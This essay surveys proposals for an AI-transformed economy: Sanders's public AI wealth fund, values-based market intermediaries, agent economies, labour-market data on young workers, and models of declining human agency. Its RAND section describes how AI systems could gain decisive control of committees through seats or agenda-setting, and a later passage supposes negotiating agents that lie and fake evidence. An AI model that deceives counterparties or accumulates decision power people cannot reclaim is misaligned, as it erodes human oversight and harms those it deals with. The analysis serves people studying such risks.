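Drago and Laine warn that states funded by AI may come to neglect their people. A public fund could strengthen the incentive to do so, because the government would get richer whenever AI companies became more valuable. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects that the government would then want to make sure the companies never failed.

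Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing company. The rule is useful, but Congress could pay for a rescue with other money, and a government can also protect a company by giving it contracts or delaying a safety rule. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a government with stakes in business is like a referee with "a personal stake in the teams".

The payments could also lead voters to protect AI profits. If a safety law cut the value of AI companies by a tenth, each person would lose about $103 a year under Sanders's formula, and a family of four would lose about $412. People would notice that loss more readily than an accident that the law prevented. But the same self-interest would make it harder for politicians to divert the money. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) warns that they might. It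 cites Russia, where President Vladimir Putin is draining the national wealth fund to pay for the war in Ukraine, though it considers such extreme misuse unlikely in America.

Taxes on AI profits create much the same conflict of interest, since the treasury loses revenue when profits fall. A broad consumption tax seems safer on this point. The government would still want people to spend, but it would not matter to the treasury whether they bought from OpenAI or from a competitor that put it out of business.

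### Companies that leave and people abroad

Analysts who spoke to The Center Square expect Sanders's tax to drive AI companies out of the United States. The bill would limit one way of leaving. A company that reorganised under a foreign parent would generally still count as American for tax purposes if its former shareholders owned more than half of the parent. The same would apply if its managers stayed in the United States and it kept at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income there. The bill makes an exception for companies that do substantial business in their new home country.

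These rules help less with companies that never come to America than with companies that leave. A founder who expected to lose half her stock in America would start her company there only if she believed that doing so would more than double its value. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for sovereign wealth funds. The clearest difference may be that an oil field cannot move. America's engineers and investors would still keep many companies there, so the risk of losing companies is a stronger objection to taking 50 per cent than to taking 5. A tax on AI sold to American customers would also be harder to escape, because companies would owe it wherever they were based.

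The bill declares that wealth from AI "must benefit humanity," but the fund would pay only people in the United States. This fits badly with Sanders's justification, since the writers and programmers whose work trained the models live all over the world. Sharing the same $350 billion among eight billion people would give each about $44 a year. Other governments could raise some revenue without American consent by taxing the AI services their residents buy. But a poor country whose people buy little AI would collect very little, even if foreign machines had taken over the work it used to export.

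### Income without a say

The most fundamental objection is that an income doesn't give people power over the institutions they depend on. Imagine a former nurse who lives comfortably on a public dividend. The company that runs her local hospital installs software that decides which patients may see a human doctor. She can go to another hospital if there is one, but the dividend gives her no say in the decision. When she worked there, she could have raised the problem with colleagues, refused to follow the software or gone on strike. A larger dividend would let her buy more, but it wouldn't restore any of those powers.

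Votes in a company could replace some of them. Recent American deals show that governments can separate money from control. The government's Intel stake is passive, with no board seat or right to information, as Hindustan Times reports in *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, a "golden share" lets the government veto some decisions. Sanders's fund would provide both money and votes, so the commission could oppose the hospital software if an AI company covered by the bill had made it. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think that critics of public stakes overlook such "civic dividends".

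The nurse would still have only indirect influence over the decision. She could vote for a senator, who would help choose a majority leader. That leader would draw up lists from which the president would nominate commissioners, and the commissioners would choose directors. If one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write every list. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, so she could at least see what it had done in her name. A different design could let citizens direct the fund's votes themselves. Each would have about one vote in 680 million, so they would need to organise, as they do in elections.

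The dividend and the votes could also conflict. If the commission blocked the software and the companies in the fund lost 5 per cent of their value, the nurse's payment would fall by about $52 a year. She might think that a fair price for keeping doctors available, but someone who never needed the hospital might not. Under a scheme that only paid dividends, the companies would make that choice instead of the public.

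Even with votes in the fund, she would have no work to withhold, so her say over the companies would last only as long as Congress kept the law that gave it to her.

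## The view that markets and public decisions should be rebuilt around what people value

A former nurse who lives on a public dividend is still a customer and a voter, but her purchases and votes reveal little about what she wants. When she chooses between two hospitals or two candidates, she has no chance to explain what she would change about either. Supporters of the fifth position think AI could remove this limit. Software can now interview millions of people about what matters to them and ask them later how things turned out. Governments could act on the answers, and customers could pay companies according to how much they had helped.

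Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious version of this argument in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They use the term to mean making AI systems and the institutions around them fit what people value, together rather than one after the other. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think obedient AI systems would not be enough. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's roughly thirty authors, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

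### How a wish for company becomes revenue

A woman who has moved to a new city might open a social media app because she misses her friends. The app's recommendation software records the 40 minutes she spends scrolling, but not her reason for opening the app. The company counts her as one daily active user, advertisers count the advertisements she sees, and shareholders look at quarterly revenue. Edelman and colleagues describe this chain to explain how a wish for connection gets lost, even if nobody means any harm. If an engineer found a way to get her to dinner with an old friend after five minutes on the app, all the company's figures would get worse.

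Schools have a similar problem. Political pressure centres on test scores, so parents and voters compare schools by their scores, and few people get to vote for schooling that makes pupils creative or well-rounded. Regulators could correct some of these distortions, but they often take years, while a company can change its software overnight.

### Why choices and written principles leave things out

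Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. Edelman and colleagues object that choices reflect habit, addiction and social pressure as well as what people value. Someone who puts her career before her family may do so out of ambition or out of fear of what others will think, and her choices look the same either way. A record of choices also leaves out people's reasons, so a dispute over free speech looks like a difference in taste, even though the two sides might be able to answer each other's arguments.

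Economists know about this problem, and some exclude choices people make while addicted or without full information. But someone then has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and they can't determine that from the choices alone.

AI companies often give their models written principles instead. Suppose a model is told to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply them so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The word "helpful" does not settle which is right. Written statements can also be slogans. A person who writes "Family Values" may have a view about child welfare or may just be loyal to a political camp. These criticisms apply better to short lists of principles than to long documents that give reasons and examples. Edelman and colleagues themselves exempt the law, though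 it is also written, because it comes with precedents and procedures for interpreting it.

Their alternative is a thick model of value, a structured record of what people care about, with rules for what may count as a value. One rule might admit only things that a person considers part of living well, not just a means to something else. Another might require a connection to choices she has made. If she said "I want to be healthy," an assistant that used such a model would first find out whether she cared more about a long life or about enjoying physical activity, rather than take her words as an order to improve her blood tests.

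In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Joe Edelman offered a simpler way to recognise a value. People don't mind if others have different tastes, such as preferring vanilla to chocolate, but they expect everyone to follow the same norms, such as driving on the same side of the road. With a value, they may hope to find a wiser version than their own, as a new manager might want to learn from someone who is good at hiring.

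Whoever writes the rules for what counts as a value gains some power over the results. Edelman and colleagues would leave out "acquiring wealth", for example, because it is only a means to other ends. A person who grew up poor might disagree. Edelman would test a format by checking that it can express values people already hold and cannot express nonsense. This test would catch a badly designed format, but people could still disagree about borderline cases. The paper describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few in use.

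### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) give the main working example in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*. With funding from OpenAI, they recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and asked each how a chatbot should answer one of three questions. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent wants to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third is about what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021.

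Each participant first talked to an interviewer built on the AI model GPT-4. If she began with a slogan, it asked about her own choices and what she had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to, and she could edit the card. About 97 per cent of participants ended up with one.

GPT-4 also wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three of these and judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting map, called a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes.

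The researchers used PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, to find the leading values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that other arrows point to. Many participants might judge "lay out every option" wiser than "give firm advice", and a few might judge "help her find out what matters to her" wiser still. A vote count would favour laying out the options, but PageRank can favour helping her find out what matters, because support for the first value also counts towards the one that improves on it.

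This may help the method recognise experience. The researchers found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants described most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly when values were ranked by direct votes. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it concerns one value on one question.

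Edelman and colleagues report that 89 per cent of participants agreed that both the process and its output were fair, but the original question was narrower. Klingefjord and colleagues showed each participant her own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their own value's position was fair. Separately, 89.1 per cent felt that the process represented them well. These figures are high for a subject like abortion, but participants were judging the map and had not seen how a model trained on it would behave.

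The interviews may have changed what some people meant. According to Edelman and colleagues, people who wanted an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up considering things such as whether the girl could consult trusted mentors. A devout Christian might object that this leaves out the Bible's authority, which was the point of the original answer. Still, participants who began with ideological statements were no less likely than others to say their values expressed what they cared about.

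The stories raise a more serious doubt. The researchers had GPT-4 write each one to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they do not know how much a convincing story could sway people. They could test this by also showing participants the same changes in reverse.

The method also cannot resolve conflicts in which one side must lose, as Klingefjord and colleagues admit. For these, they suggest voting or separate models for different groups. How to divide the income from machines could easily be such a conflict.

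### From values to public decisions

Edelman and colleagues would also use moral graphs in government. They imagine a company whose AI obtains permits for a large construction project before the residents it will displace can organise. AI representatives with a record of the residents' values could respond just as quickly, negotiating limits on the project and giving reasons that anyone could check.

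Such a representative would have to guess what residents would accept. If they valued both jobs and their old neighbourhood, it would have to estimate which they would put first in a case they had never considered. A government could give residents 90 days to overturn the representative's decisions, but the company could not safely build until that period ended, and much of the speed would be lost. Edelman and colleagues leave open how these agents could stay democratic while working too fast for people to supervise. The company would also need a reason to negotiate. A law could provide one by giving the representative power over permits, but existing officials would first have to agree to share that power.

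### How a market intermediary would work

A market intermediary is a proposed AI-run buyer's agent that pools customers, assesses how they fared and pays suppliers accordingly. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit research group Edelman co-founded, set out a design in *Market Intermediaries* in June 2025. Edelman and his co-author, Oliver Klingefjord, argue that companies now charge for whatever is easy to measure, such as hours or subscriptions, and that a single customer is too small to negotiate anything better.

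Take 1,000 people who have moved to new cities and want an AI assistant to help them make friends, not keep them company itself. The institute's design has five parts, which would deal with them as follows:

1. The assessor interviews them about what they want and asks again during the year whether they are getting it. It also has to guard against cheating, such as an assistant that offers users a free month for a good report.
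2. The bundler puts these 1,000 people into one group, because they want similar things, and looks for companies that could serve them.
3. The contract builder turns their aims into a contract with a floor price, which the company receives whatever happens, and a ceiling price for complete success.
4. The central mechanism chooses a company by comparing bids, how confident each bidder seems and how well it has done before.
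5. Working capital financing lends to the company, or insures it, while it waits for the results.

Suppose that the assistant normally costs $240 a year, so the group is worth $240,000. One company offers a floor of $180 and a ceiling of $300 per user. A more cautious competitor offers a floor of $220 and a ceiling of $250. If s is the share of users who make the friends they hoped for, the bolder company's payment per user is:

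$180 + ($300 − $180) × s

For the whole group, the two contracts would pay:

| Users who succeed | Floor $180, ceiling $300 | Floor $220, ceiling $250 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $216,000 | $229,000 |
| 50% | $240,000 | $235,000 |
| 70% | $264,000 | $241,000 |

A company earns more from the wider range than from the narrower one only if it can help more than about 44 per cent of users. The intermediary can therefore infer from the company's choice something about how well it expects to do. The wider range also gives the company a stronger reason to improve. Raising the success rate from 50 to 70 per cent would bring in another $24,000, so the company could spend up to $24 per user on features that help people meet. Under an ordinary subscription, it would earn nothing extra for this and might lose users who no longer needed the assistant.

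At a 70 per cent success rate, the company would receive $180,000 during the year and the other $84,000 only after the final interviews, so it might need a loan. The intermediary would also need money of its own, because if each user had paid the usual $240, it would owe the company $24,000 more than it had collected. It could cover this from reserves built up when other contracts went badly, or charge users more when they succeeded.

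### Why a supplier would sign, and who would be in charge

A company that already collects $240,000 from these users has little reason to exchange it for an uncertain sum. The Meaning Alignment Institute relies on scale to change this. It accepts that Google would never manage a billion separate $20 contracts, but thinks a large company might negotiate over a group. Edelman suggested on The Jim Rutt Show that an intermediary could bring Anthropic 10,000 users and go through its existing business sales department. At $240 each, they would be worth $2.4 million a year, which is not much to a leading AI company. A smaller competitor seems more likely to sign, because it would gain new customers.

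A commenter on the institute's proposal pointed out that results often depend on things the supplier cannot control. A gym, for example, cannot make its members turn up. A high floor price protects the supplier from this risk but weakens its incentive to improve results. Under the cautious company's contract, raising the success rate from 50 to 70 per cent would bring in only $6,000 more.

Suppliers also have to satisfy investors. The podcast's host, Jim Rutt, described a cereal company whose chief executive adds sugar, sees the share price rise and sells his shares before anyone deals with the damage. Edelman replied that something better would have to replace the investment market as well as the market for cereal. Replacing both markets is far more ambitious than organising customers to buy together.

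An intermediary that served millions of people would hold intimate records about them, spend their money and judge whether their lives had improved. The Meaning Alignment Institute would require intermediaries to be audited nonprofits with open methods, and would let several compete in each market so that dissatisfied members could leave. Edelman said concentration of power was perhaps the danger his group thinks about most, and did not claim to have solved it. Competition also weakens bargaining power, since ten intermediaries with 1,000 members each have less of it than one with 10,000. The nonprofit rule may also come under pressure. In a discussion on its funding page, the institute said it planned a for-profit spin-off, which it wanted to protect from bad incentives.

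An intermediary changes what suppliers must do to earn its members' money, but it provides no income to people who have lost their wages. The institute says its design can improve markets without state intervention, but people with neither wages nor property would still need income from a public fund or from taxes on the machines.

### The planned pilot

The institute planned to test an intermediary with 200 people in the summer of 2025. It chose the market for social events, where organisers are small and results come quickly. An undated funding proposal, *LLM Market Intermediaries*, schedules the test for the autumn and describes how it would work. Software would interview participants about their unmet social needs and spend $100 on each. Organisers would receive the money only if participants reported a meaningful and positive experience. The researchers would compare the results with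 those of a control group that spent its own money in the usual way.

This comparison would favour the intermediary, because its users would get $100 of free outings and the control group would not. Giving both groups $100 would be fairer. Even a clear success would show little about whether a powerful company would accept such terms, since someone who organises dinners needs customers far more than Google does. The institute also warned that a test with 200 people might miss the cheats and speculators that a large market would attract.

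The project got its funding, and the Meaning Alignment Institute reported that work was well under way and that it hoped to share early results soon. In August 2025 the institute's *Looking for testers for a Social App* invited people to try an app that suggests activities for friends, with the contracts to come later. No results from the pilot appear to have been published, and the institute's newsletter page listed none in April 2026. The contracts, which are the new part of the idea, therefore have no published test.

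### Markets for AI agents

If AI agents do much of the buying and selling, people could also write new rules for the markets where these agents trade. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the AI company Google DeepMind, call a set of such markets a sandbox economy. They ask whether people design these markets or let them emerge by accident, and how easily events inside them can affect the human economy. They expect that without deliberate effort, a vast agent economy will emerge with few barriers between it and the human economy.

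Tomašev and colleagues want barriers around agent markets partly because agents can trade faster than people can react. Automated trading programs are thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency for agents could help contain a similar crash, if regulators controlled its exchange for ordinary money. But a completely sealed market would be useless, since agents have to book real hotel rooms and buy real electricity. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that no single company or government decides how open the boundary is. A firm that kept its agents behind a barrier might lose business to one that did not, so firms would have to agree to use barriers or a government would have to require them.

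Separate markets could also have fairer rules. In an example from the paper, two people's assistants compete for the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for payment in the agents' currency, which it can spend on something its user cares about more. If every user started with the same amount of this currency, the room would go to the person who wanted it more, not to the richer one. But if people could buy the currency with dollars, the richer person could outbid the other again. A barrier between the two economies would therefore protect equality inside the market as well as contain crashes.

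Equal budgets would not make the assistants equally good. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Small advantages could add up quickly because machines can make so many deals. An assistant that gained one cent more on each deal would earn its user about $37 more a year if it made ten deals a day, but $3,650 more if it made a thousand. A government could give everyone a good assistant, much as it provides public defenders, but people who could pay for more computing might still do better.

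Someone also has to enforce contracts between agents. A court can make a company keep its promises because it can find the company and seize its property. But an agent may own nothing, and its operator can copy, rename or delete it. Hadfield and Koh therefore consider what legal institutions such agents would need, including ways to identify them and to hold someone responsible for what they do. Letting agents own property would give courts something to seize, but machines could then build up wealth of their own. Requiring each agent's human owner to put up a deposit would also give courts something to seize, without creating that risk.

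### Bargaining by personal agents

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposes that personal AI agents could bargain directly over the harm people do one another. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle these conflicts efficiently themselves if bargaining took no time or money and everyone's rights were clear. In practice, bargaining takes so much time that people usually put up with the harm or ask a government to forbid it. Agents could bargain quickly and at little expense, within limits set by the state.

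For example, a company might earn $1,500 a month by flying delivery drones over 500 homes at night. Avoiding the noise is worth $4 a month to each household, or $2,000 in total. If the company has the right to fly, the households could pay it $1,750 a month to stop. The company would be $250 better off, and each household would pay $3.50 and gain 50 cents. That gain is too small to justify attending a monthly meeting, but agents could arrange the deal at almost no cost.

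Easier bargaining would not make the agents honest. Each household's agent would have a reason to claim that the noise was harmless, so that the neighbours would pay for silence. An agreement that took effect only if 450 households joined would make this lie less likely to succeed but would not prevent it. Rutt raised a similar objection when Edelman described agents that find good tenants for a rental property. He expected a would-be tenant's agent to lie and set up fake websites as evidence. Edelman agreed that such markets would need ways to check reputations, but said many others were already working on them.

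Personal agents also seem better suited to disputes among neighbours than to deals with a powerful supplier. The Meaning Alignment Institute argues that an agent acting for one person would have no more bargaining power than that person, so the institute wants to pool customers. The two ideas could work together if personal agents negotiated with intermediaries and the intermediaries dealt with suppliers.

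Bargaining also favours people who have money. If half of the 500 households could afford nothing, the rest would offer at most $1,000. The flights earn $1,500, so the drones would keep flying, even though the noise bothered everyone as much as before. If the households instead had a legal right to quiet nights, the company would have to offer $2,000 to compensate them all. That is more than the flights earn, so the company would stop them, and no household would have to pay.

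## What has happened so far to people's work and agency

All five positions start from the possibility that employers and governments will need people less. Hiring and payroll records partly show whether this has begun. Loss of agency is harder to observe, because people who hand their decisions to a machine may keep their jobs and income and notice only that their days have become easier.

### Jobs across the economy

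American firms have taken up AI quickly, though most still report no use of it. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* reports that 3.7 per cent of firms in the Census Bureau's regular business survey said they used AI in September 2023. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported a rise from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. The Bureau changed its question in November 2025, according to the data notes to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), so some of the growth since 2023 may come from the new wording. The survey also counts firms rather than tasks, so a shop whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has automated its call centre.

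Labour's share of national income is a poor measure of AI's effects so far. It had been falling for decades before firms had anything like today's systems, so a further drop might only continue that trend.

Employment is a more direct measure, and employers have not cut jobs on a large scale. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, which runs the payrolls of firms with more than 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 per cent even in the group most exposed to language models.

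Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records and similarly found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT came out.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The totals hide a sharp difference by age. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 per cent, while in the other three it grew by about 10 per cent. If both started at 100, the exposed jobs would have reached 110 by keeping pace and instead dropped to 89:

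89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

The study's headline figure is a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in exposed jobs grew by about 10 per cent.

Firms produced the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by losing or dismissing more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. This looks like the first stage of what Drago and Laine call pyramid replacement, in which a firm stops hiring juniors. The later stages, in which managers and senior staff go too, have not appeared in these data. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in California that found tentative signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

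The way people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on what people ask its model Claude to do, and sorts the requests into those that hand over a task and those that ask for help with one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched these data to occupations. In occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation (a typical distance) above average, employment of the youngest workers grew about 10 percentage points less. A high share of requests for help was not linked to falling employment, and was linked to slightly faster growth for workers over 40. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of steering, who distinguish tools that replace workers from tools that make them more productive. But the data only describe how people use Claude, and an employer may have bought a quite different AI tool.

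Base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up much of the pay in some highly exposed occupations.

The first of three reasons to be careful with the 19 per cent is education. Graduates hold most of the exposed jobs, and when the researchers adjust for this, the most exposed young workers lag the least exposed by 9 percentage points instead of 18. The smaller figure is better if something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But if AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

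Another is that the exposed jobs boomed before they slumped. Their position relative to other jobs improved by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since worsened by about 30. So about 13 points of the decline reversed the earlier gain, and the remaining 17 or so took these jobs below their starting position.

The last concerns the sample, which leans towards large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll records but about 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is too small to tell apart from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. The finding therefore seems fairly secure for young office workers but shaky for young workers in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say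 they have not shown that AI caused them.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* gives a reason to doubt that it did. Unemployment has risen over the last three years among young people with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. This evidence would be stronger if AI threatened only graduate work, but in the payroll data, employment also fell in the most exposed of the occupations that employ few graduates, a group that includes receptionists and bank tellers.

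### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that researchers have blamed AI too soon. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Their rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. A study that measures only AI exposure may therefore pick up the effect of remote work.

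Their explanation is that employers hire beginners partly as an investment. A junior takes up a senior colleague's time, and the firm benefits later when she becomes a senior herself. If she works from home, supervising her takes more effort and she learns more slowly, so the investment is worth less and the firm prefers someone with experience.

To separate the two causes, they assembled records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered alone, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict that juniors' share of new hires falls by around 5 percentage points more in an occupation two standard deviations more exposed than another. When they include both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remains, but that of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from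 zero. In their example, by 2025 remote work had shifted roughly one in every 20 new financial analyst hires from a junior to a senior, relative to carpenters.

They also checked firms and regions that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022. These later hired relatively fewer juniors than others with a similar mix of occupations. This test does not rely on guesses about which jobs people could do from home.

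The timing also supports their view. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a New York Fed analysis that found remote work, not AI, explained rising unemployment among young graduates.

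When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's remote-work data to their own calculation, the lag of the most exposed young workers fell only from 18 points to 15. Growth was also slower in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home. AI exposure still predicted a fall in juniors' share of hiring when they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could. They suspect that the two studies' results differ because of the data, since they use payrolls and Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements.

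This dispute is unresolved. Something other than ChatGPT must have started the decline, and remote work is a good candidate. But the gap was still widening in mid-2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end, and they say they have not ruled out large effects of AI. Deming thinks the two causes work together, because remote work broke junior jobs into separate tasks that are assigned and returned online, which made them easier to give to a machine.

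Lambert and Schindler think managers can learn to train beginners remotely, so a slump caused by remote work could correct itself as better habits spread. If AI is the main cause instead, better AI would probably make the slump worse.

A payroll study that follows the same surviving firms for five years will miss the jobs that new firms create. According to the subtitle of *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, job losses show up before job creation. The paper compares existing firms with later entrants in 84 American industries between 1978 and 1998, when computers were spreading through offices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave their payroll sample, but ADP, which supplied the data, has few very small clients, and new firms usually start small.

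All these employers still depended on people. A firm that hires fewer juniors but keeps its experienced staff must still treat them well enough that they stay. Its behaviour is therefore not evidence of how it would treat people if it needed none of them, which is what the pessimists' forecast is about.

### Who makes the decision

People can keep their jobs but no longer decide anything in them. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), by two researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, tries to make this loss of agency measurable. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions.

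Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a matter if they agree. Take a hospital committee of five doctors that decides by majority which treatments to fund. Any three of them form a decisive coalition, and it is a minimal one, because it would fail if anyone left. There are ten such trios. AI can reduce the doctors' control in three ways:

- **Disenfranchisement.** The hospital lets software handle more of the cases and removes doctors from the committee. With three left, any two can settle a matter. With none left, no person decides.
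- **AI enfranchisement.** The hospital gives seats to AI systems. If they hold two of the five, only one of the ten trios consists entirely of people. If they hold three, none does, and the systems can outvote the doctors whenever they agree with one another.
- **Agenda control.** Doctors keep all five seats, but software picks the three treatments they will vote on out of a possible forty.

Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of these, because people never see the options the software has left out. Counting the committee's votes would not reveal it. Someone would have to check whether the doctors would have wanted any of the other 37 treatments.

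Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. At the far end of the process, a single minimal coalition decides everything. This would also be true under a human dictator, so the third measure is needed to distinguish rule by machines from rule by one person.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from such a state. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back. By then, people might lack the skills to use it. And removing the systems from thousands of procedures at once would be expensive and complicated.

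RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) suggests some warning signs that observers could track: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system's authority covers one task or many. The trend matters more than any single reading, since each decision to delegate may be sensible on its own.

Doctors may override a system's recommendations less often because the system has improved or because they are checking it less carefully. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in 100 recommendations, and a doctor catches and overrides 8 of them. If an improved version makes only 2 mistakes and she catches both, her override rate falls by three-quarters, although she is checking at least as carefully as before. The rate would fall just as far if the system had not improved and she caught only 2 of its 10 mistakes. A hospital could distinguish the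 two cases by inserting a few recommendations it knew to be wrong and counting how many she caught.

The RAND work presents a model and proposes what to measure. It contains no measurements from real committees, ministries or firms, so nobody can yet use it to tell how far the process has gone.

### When people stop learning for themselves

One of Boudreaux's reasons is that people may lose the skills to take decisions back. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) present a more detailed economic model of a similar problem in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They ask what happens to a community's shared knowledge if its members get good personal advice from machines.

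In the model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. A woman investing her savings needs general knowledge, such as how shares differ from bonds, and specific knowledge, such as how much risk she can stand. Each makes the other more useful. She usually acquires both at once, and what she learns adds a little to what everybody knows. Similarly, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own software and may also post the solution on a public forum. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) uses this case to show that people contribute too little to shared knowledge even without AI, because the programmer does the work but other people get most of the benefit from the post.

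If an AI agent tells her the fix, she loses her main reason for doing the work. She is no worse off, and may be better off, but the forum gets no post.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to one line. If G is the stock of general knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, e is people's average effort, λ is how much that effort adds to the stock and δ is the fraction of it that goes out of date each year, then:

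next year's G = (1 − δ) × G + λ × e

The stock stops changing when additions equal losses, at G = λe/δ. If a tenth of the stock goes out of date each year (δ = 0.1), λ is 0.08 and people make full effort (e = 1), the stock settles at 0.8. If AI advice then leads people to halve their effort, the stock falls towards 0.4.

People gain less from learning about their own case when they understand little about the subject in general, so a smaller stock of general knowledge may reduce effort further. If effort drops to 0.2, the stock moves toward 0.16. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a community can have two stable levels of general knowledge, one high and one zero, with a threshold between them. More accurate AI raises the threshold. Past a certain accuracy, the high level is no longer stable, and the community ends up with no general knowledge whatever level it started from. Its members would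 still get excellent personal advice but would no longer know enough to use it.

So a moderately accurate AI adviser can leave people better off in the long run than a very accurate one. Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making AI advice less accurate, though in their model, better ways of pooling what people learn would help without reducing accuracy.

Collapse requires people to cut their effort sharply when AI improves, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured how much they cut it. Doctors who must keep training to keep their licences would go on learning no matter how good their software became. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they find.

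The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already false in some areas, since AI has helped scientists design new proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues partly address this in an extension where AI generates its own knowledge. Some general knowledge then survives, but people's own contribution can still disappear, provided the machine's knowledge is not a perfect substitute for theirs. That version seems more realistic but hardly more comforting for human agency, because although the community would know a good deal, most of that knowledge would come from machines.

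Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats each generation as identical people who all learn from scratch, and leaves out the older people who teach the young. Their teaching would slow the decline, but it depends on what they learned when they were young themselves. If firms keep hiring fewer beginners, fewer experienced people will be available to teach in thirty years.

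The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The comparison is a good one because a general loss of interest in such forums would have shown up there too. The study establishes that people asked fewer questions in public. But as Kallel and El Louadi note, people may still be working out the same problems in private chats and company wikis, in which case the knowledge still exists but is no longer public.

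### More capable, or more dependent

Studies of individual users have had mixed results. The strongest evidence that AI makes people more capable comes from a large field study of customer support agents by Brynjolfsson and co-authors. Agents resolved issues faster when an AI assistant gave them relevant background on each problem, and beginners gained much more than experienced staff. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) reports that the researchers attribute this partly to the assistant spreading the best agents' methods to everyone else. In a separate experiment, Noy and Zhang found that professionals with an AI tool finished writing tasks faster and did them better.

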